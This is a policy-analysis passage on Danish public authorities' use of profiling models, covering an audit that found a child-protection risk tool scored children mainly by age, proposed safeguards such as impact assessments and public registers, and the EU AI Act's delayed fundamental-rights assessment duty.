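The 21% shows that the tool influenced social workers, but not that they trusted it too much, because nobody knows which scores were right. The other 79% doesn't prove that they judged independently, since it presumably includes cases where they and the tool agreed from the start. The trial also guarded against the tool's influence by requiring social workers to commit to their own answer before seeing the tool's. Its influence could well be greater in a busy office where they see the score first.

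### What the audit found

Hansen and colleagues obtained the tool's structure and coefficients through a freedom-of-information request, but not its training data, code or evaluation results. They reviewed the method and then tested the formula on invented children's cases, changing one circumstance at a time. The final model is a weighted sum of nine variables, which the developers selected from almost 300. The nine include the child's age, recent reports, the type of report, and earlier measures and placements outside the home.

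Age has the largest weight. By the published coefficients, each extra year adds about 0.011 to the raw score and one extra recent report adds about 0.044, so four birthdays count for about as much as a new report of concern. The raw score then becomes a number from 1 to 10, with these results:

| Simulated child | Score |
|---|---|
| Newborn, no reports | 1 |
| Newborn, one report of a parent's substance abuse | 6 |
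| 12-year-old, one less serious report, such as skipping school | 7 |
| 17-year-old, no reports | 8 |
| One-year-old, one report of physical or sexual abuse | 8 |

The tool would not have scored a 17-year-old whom nobody had reported, so that row shows only the effect of age. But the case of the real two-year-old suggests that the problem was not limited to hypothetical children. Under the formula, a single counted report would have raised that child's score to 2, so the tool seems not to have counted the report that the social worker was assessing. If so, the infants in the table would have scored even lower in practice.

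The likely cause is the way the developers defined maltreatment. They trained the model on about 120,000 reports from 2014 and 2015, and counted a child as maltreated if, within six months, there was a placement outside the home, a new serious report or a preventive measure. Teenagers have more reports and placements, perhaps partly because small children can't tell anyone what is happening to them. The model may therefore be fairly good at predicting what the authorities will do but poor at identifying children in danger. Its predictions could also be self-fulfilling, because if a high score leads a social worker to place a child outside the home, that placement counts as a correct prediction.

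Hansen and colleagues call the result age discrimination and advise municipalities not to use the tool. The simulations support this advice, at least for a tool that staff would read as a measure of danger. A score of 10 means only that the child is in the top tenth of the model's predictions, not that maltreatment is likely. Hansen and colleagues also complain that the developers standardised the variables before separating training data from test data, but this is probably less serious. Doing this can inflate a model's measured accuracy, but averages over about 120,000 reports barely change when the test cases are left out.

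Without the training data, the auditors couldn't test for bias by ethnicity or measure the effect of poverty. They expect poorer families to get higher scores, because municipalities with more poverty also start more preventive measures. But a correlation between municipalities doesn't show how the tool treats individual families.

Nobody told the families in the trial that an algorithm had assessed their case, so they had none of the protections that depend on being notified. According to the project's documents, the tool would be unusable if parents had to consent. The team later paused further trials of a new version because of doubts among independent legal experts, and that version was still on hold when the audit came out.

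### The case for more even treatment

The developers hoped a model would make assessments more consistent, because it gives the same score to the same information whoever is on duty. Consistency is itself a matter of rights, since a child's protection shouldn't depend on which municipality the family lives in or which social worker opens the report. Udbetaling Danmark likewise told Institut for Menneskerettigheder that its models make casework more uniform, reveal errors earlier and spare people unfounded enquiries. The institute accepts that a model's mistakes may be more predictable than a caseworker's, because the authority can find out in advance where they are most likely.

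But if the model's criterion is flawed, the flaw is applied consistently too. A model that overlooks neglected toddlers does so everywhere it is used, whereas a social worker with the same blind spot affects only their own cases. The principle of equality also requires authorities to treat different cases differently. Social workers in the trial said that they first ask whether a child is safe now and then what will happen in the long run if the family gets no help, and a single score can't cover both. Consistent scores also don't guarantee consistent decisions, because one social worker may respond to a score by raising their own assessment from 4 to 8 while another leaves theirs unchanged.

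Still, a consistent error is easier to find and correct. Hansen and colleagues could show the effect of age because the coefficients were written down, whereas a social worker's intuition can't be inspected in this way. A proper test would give the same files to several social workers, with and without the tool, and compare their assessments with each other and with what later happened to the children. The 21% figure can't replace such a test because it measures how often people changed their minds, not whether they came closer to agreement or to the truth.

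## The proposed safeguards and the limits of EU regulation

Hansen and colleagues showed how age affected the child protection scores, but only about five years after social workers had used them on real reports. Most of the safeguards that Jørgensen has helped to propose would have such checks done before an authority starts using a model. The longest list of safeguards, addressed to politicians, is in the 2021 report from Institut for Menneskerettigheder.

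### The 2021 proposals

The central proposal is that an authority carry out an impact assessment while deciding whether to have a model, and repeat it while developing and using the model. The authority would have to state its legal basis, explain why the model suits the task and consider alternatives. It would also have to assess the risks of unlawful decisions, excessive data and discrimination, say how far anyone can explain the results, and arrange supervision. In the case of the woman whose brother moved in, someone should ask during this assessment how many honest families have two adults at one address.

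The GDPR already requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data, which the institute believes includes profiling models. The institute wants a more specific assessment because the GDPR version has no questions about profiling, only partly covers Danish administrative law and does not have to be published. In practice, authorities may also look only at data protection, although the assessment should cover all rights under EU law. Publication is probably the most valuable addition, because otherwise the assessment may be read only by people who want the model.

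The institute proposes that the Danish digitalisation agency keep a public register of every profiling model that authorities use on citizens, including the assessments or extracts from them. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened registers of public AI systems in 2020. The institute argues that authorities should disclose that a model exists and broadly how it works, even though investigators sometimes need to keep a fraud case secret. The woman, or a journalist, could use the register to find out that there was a model to ask about, though it wouldn't explain why she was selected.

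People would learn more under a proposed change to the Danish data protection act. An authority would have to tell them which of their data it uses in a model that supports or makes a decision about them. This would close the gap that lets authorities reuse data without notice when the purpose isn't control. However, a list of forty variables still wouldn't show people which ones affected the decision.

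The institute proposes adding two rules on fully automated decisions to the Public Administration Act. Parliament would have to permit the automation explicitly, and authorities could automate only decisions under rules with clear criteria. The second rule protects people with unusual circumstances, because a model can't exercise discretion on their behalf. But parliament could unintentionally weaken this protection, because under a 2018 political agreement it tries to write "digital-ready" laws, which favour objective criteria over discretion. If it replaces a rule that calls for judgement with a fixed number of days, the decision becomes suitable for automation, but the law no longer allows for unusual cases. The institute recognises this danger, but its proposal protects discretion only where parliament has kept it.

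The larger gap concerns models that support decisions. The institute sees no need for a separate statute for them, because an authority must already have a legal basis for the decision itself. The institute's two strictest rules would therefore not have applied to Gladsaxe, Udbetaling Danmark or the child protection trial. For such models it relies mainly on guidance from the Ministry of Justice, which would cover impact assessments, the citizen's right to comment, automation bias and the reasons for a decision. Guidance is faster to introduce than a law, but authorities can ignore it more easily.

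In 2021 Denmark had no specific rules on supervising public AI. The ombudsman, the data protection regulator, the Board of Equal Treatment, the appeals bodies and the courts each oversaw part of it. The institute wanted them to cooperate, build up technical knowledge and receive the impact assessments, and it advised against gathering all the expertise in one place. An appeals body that handles social cases may well spot a bad variable sooner than a general algorithm inspector would. The drawback is that a model with minor problems in several areas may not be a priority for any of these bodies.

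### Three proposals from 2022

In March 2022, Jørgensen, Albris and Bosse made three further proposals in *Sæt mennesket i centrum*, a paper written for a technology commission under Djøf, a Danish professional association. They also named a drawback of each proposal, which is unusual for a policy paper.

The proposed "transparency guarantee" would apply whenever an authority had used AI in a decision or assessment. The citizen would get a written account of the steps in the case and could ask the caseworker which data and criteria had counted, at what point they were used, and whether the caseworker had followed or overruled the system. The guarantee would also cover decision support, unlike the GDPR's right to information about a model's logic. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a 2020 Djøf survey in which 68% of Danes knew little or nothing about how authorities share their data with each other.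 They concede that the guarantee may look like extra bureaucracy and that someone would have to check that authorities honour it.

They also want authorities to strengthen their frontline staff instead of replacing them, so that citizens can always talk to someone who knows the field and can question the system's output. The only cost they mention is time and money for training and tools, which seems too low. If an authority bought the system to reduce staff, keeping experienced caseworkers may cancel much of the saving.

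The remaining proposal is a risk analysis before an authority buys or develops a system, covering data protection, administrative law, discrimination and data ethics. It would require an initial investment in new procedures, which the commission hopes may become a competitive advantage. The better argument for it is that an authority can make access to the variables and test results a condition of the contract before signing, while a supplier asked for them later may call them trade secrets.

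### What Denmark has done since

In December 2021, Parliament moved in the other direction and allowed the tax administration to collect data from all other authorities and from publicly available sources, and to combine this data to develop machine-learning controls. Johan Busse, chair of the Data Ethics Council, objected that the tax administration could then collect people's posts about their New Year's Eve dinner if it considered them necessary.

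The same administration has since become somewhat more open. In spring 2024 the tax minister, Jeppe Bruus, decided that parliament should get a yearly report on the tax administration's use of AI. According to Skatteministeriet's *Skatteforvaltningens brug af kunstig intelligens*, this followed public attention to the data protection regulator's 2023 survey of AI in the public sector. The report is useful to members of parliament, but it covers only one administration, so nobody can use it to look up a municipality's models.

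Municipalities have also received some of the guidance that the institute asked for, though from their own association, KL. KL's *Risikokatalog over risici vedrørende databeskyttelse i AI-løsninger* (2025) lists typical risks and countermeasures for use in data protection impact assessments. It covers risks to the people whose data is used, but not risks to the municipality, such as fines or a damaged reputation. It doesn't replace the broader assessment of rights that the institute wanted.

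The other proposals seem to remain open. In their 2024 essay, Ratner and Jørgensen still present a public register, clearer legal limits and stronger supervision as the institute's recommendations. Küçüksu and Olsen describe Danish regulation of AI-supported decisions as fragmented and call for a framework law that would gather the legal basis across sectors. They note that Norway and Finland have updated their administrative law. The institute wanted a statute to hold back fully automated decisions, whereas Küçüksu and Olsen also want one because uncertainty about the law is stalling projects.

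A register, at least, is feasible. The Netherlands has a national one, described in the OECD's *Algorithm & AI Register* (2025), and Scotland plans to make its voluntary register compulsory for public bodies, according to ITPro's *Scottish public sector organizations will need to register AI projects*. These examples do not show whether citizens use such registers.

### Does existing law already hold authorities back?

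The best Danish evidence comes from the signature projects, forty publicly funded trials of AI in municipalities and regions. Ratner and Jørgensen report that only 24 of them were finished when the programme formally ended in spring 2024. Eight were in use, six for administration and two for planning. Authorities had closed or postponed all 18 projects meant for citizens' casework or treatment, often because the projects lacked a legal basis.

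These figures overlap. Sixteen projects were unfinished, so at least two of the 18 must count as finished, and a finished project wasn't necessarily a success. The other 22 projects had purposes further from the individual citizen, yet 14 of those weren't in use either, so the law is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A 2021 status report on the programme also mentioned problems with data quality and infrastructure.

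In child protection, all four Danish experiments with vulnerable children and young people either closed, because they lacked a legal basis and had poor accuracy, or continued without testing on real cases.

This is good evidence that ordinary Danish law can stop decision support, as the institute assumed when it saw no need for a special statute. But the law stopped many projects only after they had received public money. In 2014, the ombudsman had told authorities to work out which rules apply to each type of case before they design an IT system. If they had done so, some of these projects might never have started.

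Laage-Thomsen and Ratner, in *Kunstig intelligens i den offentlige forvaltning*, state that the programme's purpose was to gain experience. By that standard, a project that ended for lack of a legal basis wasn't a complete failure, though consulting a lawyer could have taught the same lesson for less money. Küçüksu and Olsen are more concerned and describe a "digital graveyard" of projects held up by legal uncertainty. Delaying a mail-sorting system is wasteful, but the law may be meant to delay a model that scores families.

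The restraint also depends on parliament, which must decide publicly whether to provide a legal basis for combining data but is free to provide one. Gladsaxe had no statute that allowed it to combine the data it wanted, whereas Udbetaling Danmark has had one since 2015 and the tax administration since 2021.

That decision may come up more often because the government's AI taskforce aims to free up 10,000 full-time posts. If all of them had to come from the 98 municipalities, each would need to free up about 100 on average. Eight working projects in administration and planning are a small basis for such a target, although it may still be possible because one good system can spread to every municipality. If mail sorting and rota planning don't save enough, casework is the obvious place to look, since many of the staff work there. The government would then have to lower its target or ask parliament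 for the legal basis that the signature projects lacked. Freeing up casework posts would also conflict with the 2022 proposal to strengthen frontline staff.

### Suppliers and the EU's impact assessment

The 2021 report noted that authorities almost always work with private companies on profiling models, but left the resulting problems outside its scope. Jørgensen examined them in 2026 with Anja Møller Pedersen, a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen. They argue that when an authority uses AI, power moves from a body under democratic control to the companies that develop the system. An authority that can't explain its system depends on the supplier to explain its decisions, whether the system makes the decision or only supports it.

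This applies better to the products of large technology companies than to the best-documented Danish models. Gladsaxe developed its own model, Danish researchers built the child protection tool, and a Danish pension company designs Udbetaling Danmark's models. These cases show that a public authority can depend on an outside organisation for its methods, but they provide little evidence about the power of technology giants over Danish casework.

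Jørgensen and Pedersen look to the EU's AI Act for a remedy. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires openness about others, such as chatbots, and leaves the rest largely alone. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. So must private companies that provide public services, and some users in credit and insurance, under the 2024 wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*. The assessment has to cover:

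- the work process in which the authority will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those groups;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the authority will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The authority must report the result to a supervisory body. An honest assessment of "Really Single", Udbetaling Danmark's model for unusual households, would have to name families in which several generations live together and describe what happens when the model picks them out. However, the list omits a question that the institute's version included, whether a simpler method would do, and it sets no level of risk at which the authority must give up the system.

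### Who weighs the rights

Jørgensen and Pedersen welcome the assessment because it makes authorities and companies consider all the rights a system may affect. Human rights law mainly binds states, and the UN's principles for business are voluntary, so a binding duty on companies is progress. Developers don't have to carry out the assessment themselves, but they have an incentive to build systems that their customers can defend.

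Normally a legislature decides how far the state may restrict a right and must justify the restriction as proportionate. Jørgensen and Pedersen object that the AI Act instead requires the user of a system to identify and manage the risks to rights, and leaves much of the balancing to that user. They argue that this gives the decision less democratic legitimacy, even if the user is as competent as the legislature. The Act gives citizens a safeguard but reduces elected politicians' control over what it protects.

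There are good reasons to accept this. A legislature can't foresee every variable in every municipal model, and detailed rules for one method may be useless for the next. The office that runs a system knows more than the legislature does about the people it affects. Risk-based rules also spare harmless systems, such as spam filters, from requirements that make sense for benefit control. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) goes further, arguing that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems.

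For Danish authorities, the shift may also be smaller than Jørgensen and Pedersen suggest. An authority still needs a statute for its data matching, because an impact assessment doesn't replace the legal basis. Their argument is much stronger where parliament has written a broad statute. Under the 2021 tax law, the administration largely decides which data are necessary, so an impact assessment may be the only place where anyone weighs a particular use against people's rights.

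### Relying on supervision and complaints

Because the users do the weighing, Jørgensen and Pedersen put their trust in effective supervision and in citizens who use their rights to an explanation and to complain. (The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act gave citizens no right to complain, which the institute criticised at the time.)

Complaints are the weaker half of these safeguards because people can't complain about something they don't know happened, and Jørgensen and Pedersen themselves write that citizens seldom know what part AI played in a decision. A single complaint can achieve a lot, as the ruling on relatives' data showed, but the man who complained had first found out that the agency held information about him.

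Supervision has a better record, but that record also shows that authorities neglect some duties when there is too little of it. Skatteministeriet reports that, in the regulator's 2023 survey, authorities mostly had the legal basis for their data processing in order. But according to Ratner and Jørgensen, the survey also showed that authorities weren't meeting the GDPR's requirements because they did too few impact assessments before they started using AI. The GDPR had applied for five years by then. The new EU assessment gives similar authorities a similar duty, so the survey is the closest thing to a test of it, and many authorities had neglected the old duty.

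The new assessment can build on the GDPR one, so authorities that have done the first properly will have only modest extra work, while the rest will have to start from the beginning. A supervisor that only receives completed forms would struggle to tell a careful assessment from a copied one. It would need the staff and access to test some of the models, much as Hansen and colleagues did.

### The delay until December 2027

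The duty doesn't apply yet. The rules for this group of high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July 2026.

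The Council of the European Union says that late technical standards and late national supervision made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only bought time.

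Danish authorities can already assess whom their models affect and what could go wrong, and the GDPR requires much of that assessment. Late standards are a poor excuse for putting it off, although they are a reasonable one for a company that has to prove its product meets them.

The 2026 amendments also address the shortage of data for testing for discrimination. According to the text in *AI Act Documents* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, users of high-risk systems may, in exceptional cases, process specially protected data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Udbetaling Danmark could use this to check whether "Really Single" flags honest people from some minorities more often than others. But the provision explicitly does not require anyone to carry out such a test.
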